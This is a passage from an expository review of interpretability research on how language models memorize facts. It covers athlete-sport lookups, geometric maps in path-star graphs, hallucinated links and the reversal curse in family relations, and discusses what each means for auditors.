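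*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that the arrows representing stored features can all be perpendicular only if there are no more features than dimensions. Beyond that, some must interfere. Facts about people suit this kind of compression because a model almost never has to look up two people, such as Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth, at the same position in a text. But superposition also means that one neuron can contribute to many facts and one fact can depend on many neurons, so an auditor who inspects neurons one at a time may not find what the model has stored.

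### Two explanations that failed

The team at Google DeepMind tested two accounts of how the five layers might work. In the simpler one, single-step detokenization, each neuron detects several full names and outputs everything the model has stored about those people. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but each athlete would have many neurons, each shared with different people, so the errors would average out.

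On this account, all the neurons work in parallel, and no layer depends on the results of an earlier one. But performance dropped significantly when the researchers replaced the signals passing between the layers with their averages, especially when they replaced the signals from layer 2.

The account also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, disabled the neurons one at a time and recorded the effect on each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

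For a third test, they measured whether individual neurons combine the two names themselves. If $E$ is a neuron's average activity, the measure for Michael Jordan is

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{everyone else})$$

The score is 1 for a neuron that is active only when both names are present, 0 for one that adds the names, and −1 for one that is active when either is present. In the median case, the neurons that pass the sport to the head in layer 16 did only about 23 percent of the combining, and earlier neurons did the rest.

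In the second account, hash and lookup, the early layers would scramble each name into a code nearly perpendicular to all the others, even for people who share a first name. The later layers would then match these codes to sports, much like the associative storage of the hundred towns. Scrambling alone adds no information about sports, so a probe should do no better than chance until the lookup begins and then improve sharply.

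The probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a somewhat larger rise between layers 4 and 5. It was already about 50 percent on the plain sum of the names, since some names belong mostly to players of one sport. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which a scrambler independent of the data would not do.

One result did favor hashing. If a layer only added up the names, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. In most layers, the distance between the two averages was 60 to 70 percent of what it would be for unrelated names. With randomly shuffled weights it was only 20 to 40 percent, so training seems to have made the layers better at scrambling. The researchers think the early layers may scramble names but also store some information about sports.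 They found no good way to test this, because almost any result would fit some mixture of the two.

The researchers did find one neuron with a fairly clear role. If we pick a baseball player and another athlete at random, this neuron in layer 5 is more active for the baseball player about 89 percent of the time. When the researchers fixed it at its average value, the typical probability that the model gave to "baseball" for baseball players fell from about 85 to 75 percent, so the neuron contributes to the model's performance but doesn't account for most of it. It also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", so even the clearest neuron they found isn't a reliable sign of baseball.

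The failure of two explanations doesn't rule out others. The data was also limited, since 1,500 facts are too few to reveal much about 50,000 neurons that are also used for many other things. The team therefore trained small networks to memorize random labels for pairs of numbers, a task for which they could generate as much data as they liked, and found these networks no easier to interpret.

### Can a lookup be explained without writing out the table?

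The researchers at Google DeepMind then asked whether they should have expected to succeed. They call a task pure memorization if having seen some examples is no help with new ones, apart from showing how common each answer is. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for, for instance, doesn't help much with Donovan Mitchell's team. From this definition they argue as follows:

1. If a general property of the input helped to predict the answer, old examples would help with new ones. So a pure memorization task has no such property.
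2. A network's intermediate steps can therefore represent only general properties that are irrelevant to the answer, such as "first name is George", or arbitrary mixtures of individual cases.
3. The only way to describe such a mixture is to list its value for each case. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on, with no further meaning.
4. Each neuron is then a small lookup table, and the network adds these tables together. To explain the whole, we have to write out all the inputs and their answers.

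A list of which of three sports each of the 1,500 athletes plays contains at most 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits (300 bytes). If the answers are random, no explanation that determines all of them can be shorter. The five MLP layers have roughly 250 million weights, so an account of how they produce the answers would probably be much longer than the list. An auditor who only wants to know which sports the model has stored is better off with the list.

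But the argument conflates the stored answers with the method of storing them, and an auditor might want either explained. The associative matrix for the hundred towns is a pure lookup table, yet its method takes only a few sentences to explain. The researchers allow for such explanations. They suggest, for example, that each neuron's output might be only weakly predictive, with errors unrelated to those of other neurons, so that the sum of many outputs is reliable. However, they saw no efficient way to search through such hypotheses and doubted that a correct one would be very useful. They also mention tracing an answer back to the training data that produced it, which could help an auditor judge whether to trust the answer.

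Few real tasks are pure memorization. English plurals mostly follow a rule, and a model has to memorize only the exceptions, such as "children". Facts about the same entity can also predict one another. For example, anyone who plays for the Los Angeles Lakers plays basketball. The researchers call these cases memorization with rules of thumb, and they expect the rules, but not the exceptions, to leave readable traces in the model. How much this helps an auditor depends on whether the model uses the rules. The correlations among the facts about Michael Jordan are near zero, so there is no sign that the model derives some of them from others.

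Later work has found more readable steps than the DeepMind team did. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond consistently to one entity, using 200 well-known people, places and other entities. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Reversing the sign of one neuron's activity lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing a single neuron had this kind of selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities.

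They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X" and activating the entity's neuron at that position. On questions the model could already answer, the right answer was among its top five candidates 63 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may have inflated the 63 percent figure.

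These neurons suggest that a lookup can include a recognizable step in which the model identifies the entity, before later parts of the network supply the facts. They don't refute the enumeration argument, because "is Barack Obama" is a property of a single case. The DeepMind team had considered a neuron for each entity too wasteful to be likely. The effects were weaker in the other models, and Yona and colleagues tested only popular entities. Some entities also shared a neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

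### Storing random facts by hand

One test of whether we understand how networks memorize is whether we can choose the weights by hand and store as many facts as a trained network of the same size. An early attempt came close but was inconclusive. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, boristhebrave (2025) trained a small network on a table of random bits and found that it stored about 2 bits per parameter, spread across all its neurons. The best construction by hand stored 1.58 bits per parameter.

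In July 2026, two researchers turned this test into a public challenge on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Each fact assigns a random label to a pair of tokens, so there is no pattern to discover. The researchers first trained many versions of a one-layer transformer and found that the MLP layer mattered most, while attention could be replaced by a simple sum at no cost. They therefore reduced the network to

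$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_i U_{ci}\, \max(0,\; A_{ia} + B_{ib})$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two input tokens, $i$ runs over the neurons and $c$ is a candidate label. The challenge is to find the weights $A$, $B$ and $U$ without gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that normally trains a network. There must be fewer neurons than possible input tokens.

The researchers' own solution identifies a label by the neurons that stay silent:

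1. Assign a set of neurons to each label, with as little overlap between the sets as possible.
2. Choose $A$ and $B$ so that a label's neurons are all silent for every fact with that label, and active for as many other facts as possible.
3. Make each active neuron count against the labels it belongs to. The right label then scores exactly 0, and the others usually score below 0.

With athletes in place of random tokens, a neuron that belongs to "basketball" should stay silent for basketball players and count against basketball when it fires. If Michael is the most common first name among the basketball players, it gets a weight of −1, which silences the neuron for every Michael because no surname has a weight above 1. Tim Duncan has a different first name, so both his names get 0. All other names get 1. The neuron receives −1 + 1 = 0 for Michael Jordan and 0 + 0 = 0 for Tim Duncan, so it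 stays silent for both. For George Brett, a baseball player, it receives 1 + 1 = 2 and counts against basketball. It would wrongly stay silent for a baseball player called Michael, so each label needs several neurons with different weights.

The table shows how many fewer facts these networks stored than fully trained ones.

| How the researchers set the weights | At least 90% of facts correct | All facts correct |
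|---|---|---|
| All by hand | about 9.7 times fewer | about 27 times fewer at the size reported, and worse at larger sizes |
| $A$ and $B$ by hand, $U$ by training | about 3.5 times fewer | about 3.5 times fewer |

At 90 percent accuracy, the handmade networks' capacity grew with size almost as fast as the trained networks' capacity did. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) reports a similar gap, a factor of 6 to 10, for fact-storing layers built from a formula. These gaps may not last, because soon after the challenge appeared, one of its organizers reported that AI agents had found handmade solutions that performed about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better.

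Equal capacity wouldn't show that the trained networks use the same method, though. The organizers' weights are all −1, 0 or 1, while trained weights are more spread out, and trained networks seem to mark a label with active neurons instead of silent ones. The agents' task is therefore to find solutions whose weights and activity also resemble those of trained networks.

A special case shows that a network's capacity to store facts does not guarantee an explanation of them. If the network has one more neuron than there are input tokens, it can store every possible fact perfectly. The first token switches off all the neurons but one, the second token writes the label's number into that neuron, and the extra neuron helps convert the number into an answer. An auditor could read each fact directly from a single weight in $B$, though the organizers doubt that training would ever produce such a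 network. The case also supports the enumeration argument, because $B$ is still the complete table even when the method is this transparent.

Knowing the method that trained networks use could also help an auditor. The organizer mainly hopes to tell which parts of a model's weights contain memorized facts and which contain general rules. An auditor could then read the facts in one part and check the rules in the other.

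### Reading the output of a lookup

The DeepMind researchers recommend treating the early layers as a black box and studying their output. An auditor may not need to know how five MLP layers retrieve Michael Jordan's sport if the sport is easy to read from their output. The evidence for this is good, because the readout that was right for 98 percent of the athletes came from weights that the model itself uses to produce its answer. It therefore avoids the main weakness of an ordinary probe, which may find information that the model does not use.

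Reading the output can also save work, because one reading per athlete could replace several rounds of differently worded questions. The researchers could recover the sport almost as well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name. Such a reading would show what the model has stored, but not always what it will say. Without the golf example, Pythia 2.8B often continued the sentence with "his" or "her" instead of a sport.

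Reading the output does not reduce the number of athletes to check, since their sports are as unrelated as the mayors of the hundred towns. The projection also always picks the highest of three scores, so it gives an answer for any name, even an invented one. The early layers respond more strongly to known names, which might help separate stored facts from guesses, but the researchers did not test this. Their own sample may contain some guesses, since a model choosing at random among three sports would be right about roughly 333 of 1,000 unfamiliar athletes. The researchers required a probability above 50 percent to exclude most such cases.

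The larger gap is in finding facts that nobody thinks to look for. A projection for sports finds only sports, so an auditor who wants to know what else the model has stored about Michael Jordan needs a different projection for each kind of fact. The researchers acknowledge that without understanding the lookup itself, it may be hard to verify that one has found everything the layers add. As a partial remedy, they suggest keeping only the known facts and measuring how much of the model's performance on ordinary text remains. A large drop would show that something is missing, but a small one would be reassuring only about common facts, because rare facts barely affect performance on ordinary text.

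## Path-finding in a memorized graph, isolated facts stored as a map

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that networks often store isolated facts as a map rather than as separate entries. Separate entries would seem natural for facts like which sport each athlete plays, because one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's.

The facts in their experiments are the connections in a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). They mainly used path-star graphs, which resemble a rail network with one central station and many separate lines. A small one might have three lines:

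- Hub – 17 – 42 – 8
- Hub – 5 – 31 – 26
- Hub – 12 – 3 – 40

The numbers are arbitrary names, so nothing about "40" suggests that it is on the same line as "12". Knowing that 42 connects to 8 doesn't help anyone guess what 3 connects to.

The model trains on two kinds of question. Edge questions give a station and ask for a neighbor, and they cover every connection in the graph. Path questions give the last station on a line and ask for the whole route from the hub, so the answer for 8 is Hub, 17, 42, 8. The path questions omit some lines. If they omit the third line, the model trains on the connections Hub–12, 12–3 and 3–40 separately, but never on a route to 40. The model is then tested on whether it can produce that route. The prompt contains only the last station, so the model has to rely on what its weights store.

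### Why the first step is hard

Most of the route is easy. Once the model has written "Hub, 12", it only has to recall each next station from the one before. The first station after the hub is hard because the hub connects to every line. To choose among 17, 5 and 12, the model has to work out which line station 40 is on before it has written any of the route.

With associative storage, this takes a chain of lookups. The station before 40 is 3, and the station before 3 is 12. The model has to complete the chain without writing down the steps in between. Weights that do this may exist, but they should be hard to find by training. On a line of five stations, a network that has learned to go back only two steps ends up at the wrong station. Its answers are no better than guesses, so training gets no signal that the network has made progress. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the search should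 take time exponential in the length of the line, though they have no proof for this task.

Geometric storage makes the same step easy. Suppose the embeddings of stations on the first line are close to (1, 0, 0), those on the second are close to (0, 1, 0), and those on the third are close to (0, 0, 1). The dot product of 40's embedding with that of 17 or 5 is then about 0, and with that of 12 it is about 1. The model can pick the neighbor of the hub that has the largest dot product with 40, which takes one step however long the line is.

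### Routes the model never saw

The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and up to 10,000 lines. On a graph with 10,000 lines, guessing the first station would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The path questions covered 75 percent of the lines. On the remaining lines, the models chose the right first station up to 100 percent of the time, depending on the graph. They also succeeded when the researchers trained them on only the first station of each route, which removed any help from the easier stations.

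This was surprising because the task comes from earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, who designed it to make such models fail. They put a new graph in every prompt, and transformers did no better than chance even on tiny graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced that failure, so the same kind of model can find a route through a large memorized graph but not through a small one given in the prompt.

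The embeddings suggest how the models do it. The first and last stations on a line had embeddings closer to each other than to those of stations on other lines, even when the path questions left that line out. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the transformer still failed the task after 50,000 passes through the training data, whereas ordinary models began to improve within a couple of thousand passes. Together these results are good evidence that the models use the map, although the researchers call the frozen-embedding experiment preliminary.

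The map also formed when the researchers left out the path questions and trained only on edges. When they then trained such a model briefly on path questions, it reached high accuracy on held-out lines, which suggests that the map was already there. The accuracy soon collapsed, and they attribute this to the damage further training often does to stored facts.

On the large graphs, the models succeeded only when trained on every connection in both directions, probably because of the reversal curse, in which a model that learns a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other. When the researchers added branches along each line, accuracy was above chance but much lower if the test routes shared no branches with the training routes.

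There is little independent evidence so far. In *Geometric Memory Reproduction*, Poveda (2026) trained a model of the same size on graphs with only ten lines, and it got about 60 percent of the paths right. With frozen embeddings, the model got none right, but it had also learned only 0.5 percent of the edges, so it had almost no facts to combine. The accompanying checklist, *Geometric Memory* (2026), lists none of the five requirements for the path-star experiment as fully met. Poveda ran out of computing credits before trying the graph with 50,000 nodes.

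### Four explanations that don't work

A lookup table would fit the edge questions just as well as a map, so it is unclear why training produces a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four explanations and rejected them all.

One is that the path questions force the model to organize its facts. But the map also forms when there are no path questions.

The model also appears to have room for a lookup table, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain why it stores a map instead. The embeddings in most of these models have 384 dimensions, and theory suggests that a layer of that width can store about 384², or 147,000, separate associations. The graph with 50,000 nodes has about 50,000 edges, or 100,000 counting both directions. The researchers also tested this directly on tiny graphs. They froze a small network's embeddings and trained only the matrix between them, so the network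 could store the edges only as a lookup table, and it learned every edge.

Training finds a lookup table more easily than a map. On a tiny graph with four lines, the lookup table formed in 2 training steps and the map took about 100. The conditions were not quite equal, because the lookup table formed with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.1, and the map didn't form at all at that rate. At rates of 0.01 and 0.001, the map took about 200 steps. But even if each of the lookup table's steps counted as ten, it would still have formed much sooner. The researchers conclude that models typically store facts associatively first and geometrically later, much as in grokking.

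The last explanation, that training favors the more compact solution, doesn't fit a path-star graph, because the map isn't more compact than a lookup table. With 1,024 lines of eight stations each, there are 8,192 stations, so a lookup table needs log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits to identify each station's neighbor. By the researchers' rough count, a map needs about log₂ 1,024 = 10 coordinates per station to keep the lines apart and log₂ 8 = 3 bits per coordinate to distinguish eight positions, or 30 bits per station. If they compare the size of the weights instead, the two kinds of storage come out about equal.

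The researchers acknowledge that a subtler version of one of these explanations might still be right. In a summary for general readers, they say they don't yet know why the model stores the facts as a map rather than separately.

### How a map can come from a list of neighbors

To describe the map in more detail, they used a simple version of Node2Vec, which gives each node a vector and adjusts the vectors until neighbors have high dot products. It has no matrix between the vectors, so it has nowhere to store an ordinary lookup table.

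Consider a single line of four stations, 1–2–3–4. Its adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of neighbors and a 0 everywhere else:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of $A$ assigns a number to each station so that adding up the numbers of a station's neighbors always gives the same multiple of the station's own number. That multiple is the eigenvalue. The two eigenvectors with the highest eigenvalues are

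$$v_1 = (0.37,\ 0.60,\ 0.60,\ 0.37), \quad \lambda_1 = 1.62$$
$$v_2 = (0.60,\ 0.37,\ -0.37,\ -0.60), \quad \lambda_2 = 0.62$$

For example, station 1 has only one neighbor, station 2. In the leading eigenvector, $v_1$, station 2's number is 0.60, which is 1.62 times station 1's number, 0.37. The middle stations have higher numbers in $v_1$ than the end stations. The next eigenvector, $v_2$, orders all four stations along the line, although $A$ lists only neighbors.

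To turn these into a map, we multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue and use the results as coordinates. Station 1 is then at (0.47, 0.47), station 2 at (0.77, 0.29), station 3 at (0.77, −0.29) and station 4 at (0.47, −0.47). The dot products between stations are as follows.

| Pairs | Steps apart | Entry in $A$ | Dot product on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
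| 1–3, 2–4 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix $A$ has the same value for stations two and three steps apart, but in the map these values differ. Adding the contributions of the other two eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are negative, would give back $A$ exactly and lose this distinction. So the map comes from keeping only the leading eigenvectors. This also makes it less precise, since the difference between the values for neighbors and for stations two steps apart shrinks from 1 to 0.28.

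Node2Vec's vectors follow the eigenvectors of a closely related matrix, roughly $A$ with each station's number of connections subtracted on the diagonal. The leading eigenvector of that matrix has the same value for every station, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The next is (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65), which again puts the stations in order.

Training drops the lower eigenvectors by shrinking them. If $V$ contains the vectors of all the nodes and $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step changes $V$ by

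$$\Delta V = \eta\, C\, V$$

where $C$ measures the difference between the true neighbors and the model's current predictions. At the start, the eigenvalues of $C$ are nearly all negative, so each step shrinks $V$ along the corresponding eigenvectors. With $\eta = 0.1$, an eigenvalue of −3 removes 30 percent per step and would leave about 3 percent after ten steps. An eigenvalue of −0.5 would leave about 60 percent. As the predictions improve, the eigenvalues of $C$ rise toward zero, and the leading ones get there first. Those directions stop shrinking while the others fade away. The researchers observed this even when the vectors had 100 dimensions, far more than the graph had nodes, so it doesn't depend on a shortage of space.

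The account is incomplete. It relies on the eigenvectors staying nearly the same throughout training, which the researchers observed but could not prove. It also can't explain why a transformer learns a map when it has room for a lookup table, because this version of Node2Vec has no room for one. Transformers' maps are also messier than Node2Vec's, and the researchers suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of storage.

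### Reading the map

Checking what a model was taught may not show an auditor everything it has stored. A graph with 10,000 lines and five stations per line has 50,000 connections, counting those to the hub. It also has 60,000 pairs of stations that share a line without being neighbors, none of which appear in the edge questions. An auditor who assumed the model was a lookup table would check only the 50,000 connections.

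The map doesn't shorten the audit as the towns' latitudes did, because 50,000 positions replace 50,000 connections. The auditor could also work out which stations share a line by following the list of connections from one station to the next, but would need the positions to tell whether the model has inferred this.

The positions can be hard to read because deeper networks often keep some eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. In the line of four stations, the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue is (0.37, −0.60, 0.60, −0.37), which gives neighboring stations opposite signs. An auditor who plotted such embeddings might see only disorder, although they contain the whole graph. The researchers suggest using a probe to pick out the directions that reflect the overall layout.

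An auditor also can't tell from the training data which kind of storage a model will use. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a small network on the connections of a ring. When the random starting embeddings were small (a standard deviation of 0.02), the network formed a map. When they were 50 times larger and nothing else changed, it built a lookup table. With the larger embeddings, raising the learning rate or penalizing large weights made the network form a map again.

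To tell a map from a lookup table, the researchers replaced the middle of the network with a version that can only stretch or flip the directions in the embeddings. If every neighbor still scored higher than every non-neighbor, the embeddings alone contained the graph. In one network with small starting values, neighbors led by at least 7.87, which confirmed a map. In the network with the lookup table, a non-neighbor outscored a neighbor by as much as 0.75. An auditor could use this test on a network this small, but the researchers don't know how to separate the two kinds of storage in a deep one. If a transformer mixes them, its answers may differ from the map wherever a separate entry overrides it.

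### False links

On the map of four stations, stations 1 and 3 have a dot product of 0.22 although no track connects them directly. This closeness correctly suggests that they are on the same line, but it could also wrongly suggest that they are neighbors. Whether an inference from the map is valid therefore depends on what the model uses the map for.

Ravfogel and colleagues studied the errors that such storage produces. They gave a one-layer transformer 4,096 entities and 16 relations, with random answers, so it had 65,536 unrelated facts to learn. A model with trainable embeddings needed 128 dimensions to learn them all, while one with frozen random embeddings needed at least 512. When the researchers made the embeddings too small, 78 to 84 percent of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same entity, as if the model had given a person's workplace instead of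 their birthplace. Random errors would match such an answer 0.37 percent of the time. At about 57 percent accuracy, these mix-ups made up 84 percent of the errors with trained embeddings and 39 percent with frozen ones.

This pattern could help an auditor infer how a model stores its facts and predict which wrong answers to expect. But it also makes errors harder to notice, because a city where someone worked is a more plausible birthplace than a random word. Ravfogel and colleagues haven't tested whether the errors of pretrained language models follow the same pattern.

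Structure can also produce false facts when a model has plenty of capacity. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that valid inferences and some hallucinations come from the same mechanism. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may reasonably infer that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that Alice codes in Java, the same mechanism may lead it to infer that Raul codes in Java.

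The researchers tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using made-up people. Every person had a first fact, such as a city, but only 20 percent also had a second, such as a language. For the other 80 percent, the researchers checked where each model ranked the matching second fact among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. For real pairs of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13 in every model. For arbitrary pairs, such as sports and kinds of music, it was below 1 in half of the 20 combinations of model and topic.

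The arbitrary results are uneven. A model that knew only the five possible candidates and ordered them at random would have an average rank of 2. Three of the 20 combinations were worse than that, and several others were only slightly better. The risk to an auditor is that a model can pick up a coincidence in its training data and apply it to people about whom it has learned no such fact. "Hallucination" is a debatable word for this, since a person who met four Parisians who all coded in Java might expect the same of a fifth.

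Huang and colleagues explain the mechanism with a one-layer model that has no MLP. They stored its facts either in a single matrix or in the product of two matrices. Both versions can represent exactly the same answers, and both learned the training data perfectly, but only the product inferred the missing facts. A small table shows why. The rows are Alice and Raul, the columns are "lives in Paris" and "codes in Java", and $x$ is the missing entry:

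$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

Many values of $x$ fit the training data, so the result depends on which one training favors. With a single matrix, gradient descent favors the smallest sum of squared entries. That sum is 3 if $x = 0$ and 4 if $x = 1$, so the entry stays at 0 and the model makes no inference about Raul. With a product of two matrices, gradient descent favors the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower when the rows follow a common pattern. The nuclear norm is 2.24 if $x = 0$ and 2 if $x = 1$, so the model fills in a 1. The calculation is the same whether the second column is about French or Java.

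Noroozizadeh and colleagues doubt that this explains their maps, because edge training leaves no missing entries to fill in. But in both cases, a structure built from true facts can imply false ones. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that false links can also arise when chains of facts that a model follows often during training collapse into direct links, which the model then uses where they don't apply.

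### From graphs to language

Language models also learn maps from indirect evidence. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies word embeddings, which come from counts of how often words appear near each other. The leading eigenvectors of a table of these counts determine the shape of the embeddings, much as the adjacency matrix does for Node2Vec. The months form a circle, which remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words vary with the seasons and their links to the months were enough to put the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other shapes, including a sphere in language models' representations of stars and other objects in the sky.

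These maps are less surprising than the path-star ones, because the seasons give the training data a pattern the model can learn. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether ordinary facts about people, companies, films and other entities can be read from a language model's activity at the entity's name. For facts the models knew, a linear probe for each relation ranked the right answer first out of the whole vocabulary 53 to 55 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14 to 18 percent. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

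Language models have so far shown little sign of following long chains of stored facts as the path-star models do. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, without written reasoning, on chains of facts that each model knew individually. The models correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of questions that combined two facts, and at most 12 percent of those that combined four or more. When the prompt supplied the facts, they correctly answered at least 94 percent of questions that combined up to three facts. The path-star models showed the opposite pattern, doing better with a memorized graph than with one in the prompt.

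Training may explain part of the difference. The path-star models were trained on thousands of routes through a single graph. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models combine two facts reliably only when the second step stays within the training distribution, even if they have stored both facts correctly. This ability improves slowly with scale. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the ability to combine two facts without written steps barely appeared in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, even though the input contained the facts.

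The number of relations also affects how much a model must store. On a path-star graph, the model only needs to know which branch a node is on to find the first step. With 16 relations, two-step questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of X?" have 256 possible forms for each person, and three-step questions have 4,096. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model answering in one pass must either fit all of these answers into each embedding or keep a large lookup table elsewhere. If the model writes out the intermediate steps, each embedding needs to hold only the 16 direct answers.

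## Family trees, where a changed fact carries its consequences

Family relations are a good test of structured storage because many of them follow from others. If Emily's husband is Curtis, then Curtis's wife is Emily. If Emily's son is Jacob, then Jacob's mother is Emily. Language models often fail to draw even these one-step conclusions from the facts they have learned.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could not give her name when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a statement doesn't always produce a true one. A fair test therefore has to ask for the inverse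 relation, such as "child" for "parent".

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one direction. Part of the problem may also be retrieval. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), models that couldn't produce a name could sometimes pick it from a list of options.

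Because of the reversal curse, a right answer in one direction is no evidence about the other, so an auditor has to check every fact in both directions. If a model stored both directions in one structure, a single check would cover them.

### A thousand identical families

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model can learn such a structure. They generated 1,000 families of ten people, all with the same shape. Two pairs of grandparents each have a son and a daughter. One pair's son marries the other pair's daughter, and they have a son and a daughter. Eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister) give 36 facts per family. Each fact is a short sentence such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", meaning that Emily's husband is Curtis.

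The training text contained all 36 facts for 500 of the families. For each of the other 500, it left out the 12 father and mother facts, 6,000 in total. A model could still infer them from the son and daughter facts, because the first 500 families show how the relations are connected.

The researchers trained 27 transformers with 206 million parameters each, using nine strengths of weight decay and three random starting points for each strength. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keeps pushing it up.

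All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with weight decay below 1 consistently failed on the withheld facts. With stronger weight decay, some models failed and others got nearly everything right, depending on the random starting point.

Kim and colleagues chose two models to study more closely, one that got less than 40 percent of the withheld facts right and one that got more than 98 percent. Each family has three fathers and three mothers, so a model that guessed at random among the family's fathers would be right a third of the time. The weaker model did little better than that, so it had inferred little or nothing about individual parents.

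The task is easier than the one with the celebrities because the shared surname narrows the answer to one family, whereas a film title gives no clue to the name Daphne Barrington. The researchers also shuffled the order of each family's sentences 1,000 times, so each name often came after each of the others. This may have helped the models produce names in either direction.

### Three ways to represent a relation

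Kim and colleagues compared three forms that a relation might take inside a model. Let $s$ be the model's vector for the subject (Emily) and $o$ its vector for the object (Curtis). For a relation $r$, the forms are:

| Form | Formula |
|---|---|
| Linear map | $o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$ |
| Translation | $o \approx s + v_r$ |
| Bilinear score | $s^T M_r\, o \approx 1$ if the fact is true, 0 if it is false |

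A translation moves every subject by the same amount, which is too simple for most family relations. Emily and Curtis have the same son, Jacob, so adding $v_{\text{son}}$ to either parent's vector would have to give Jacob's vector, which is possible only if Emily and Curtis have the same vector. A linear map can send both parents to the same son, but such a map has no inverse, so the model would need separate maps to get from the son to his parents.

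The bilinear form handles both directions with one matrix. Take just Emily, Curtis and Jacob, and give them the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The score for any two people is then a single entry of the matrix, in the subject's row and the object's column:

$$M_{\text{husband}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{mother}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

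The 1 in the first matrix is in Emily's row and Curtis's column, because Emily's husband is Curtis. Transposing the matrix swaps rows and columns, which moves the 1 to Curtis's row and Emily's column. The transposed matrix therefore represents "wife".

Multiplying matrices combines relations:

$$M_{\text{mother}}\, M_{\text{husband}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 is now in Jacob's row and Curtis's column. Jacob's mother's husband is Curtis, so the product represents "father". The order matters, since the reverse product would look for Emily's husband's mother, who is not among the three, and all its entries are 0. (Kim and colleagues write the factors in the opposite order, which seems to be only a matter of notation.)

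Each person in this small example has a separate coordinate, so the matrices are lookup tables. The associative storage of the hundred towns also used a bilinear formula. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* uses a bilinear model to explain how the curse arises, so a bilinear formula alone doesn't prevent the curse.

The structured version, like the comparison of latitudes, uses the same matrix for everyone. Suppose the three coordinates stand for the roles of mother, father and son instead of three particular people. The matrices above then apply to every such family, as long as the vectors also identify the family and the score requires the two families to match. Eight matrices containing only the rules of kinship, together with 10,000 vectors, would be enough to determine all 36,000 facts about 1,000 families.

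### Reading the structure

To look for a bilinear structure, Kim and colleagues fitted one matrix per relation at each layer, using people from 125 families, and tested it on 125 other families. A lookup table would fail this test, because a matrix that lists the facts of some families contains nothing about the rest. They chose each matrix to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert X_r - A\,M_r A^T \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert M_r \rVert^2$$

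where $A$ has one row of model activity for each person, $X_r$ is a table with a 1 for each pair that stands in the relation, and the term with $\lambda$ again keeps the weights small.

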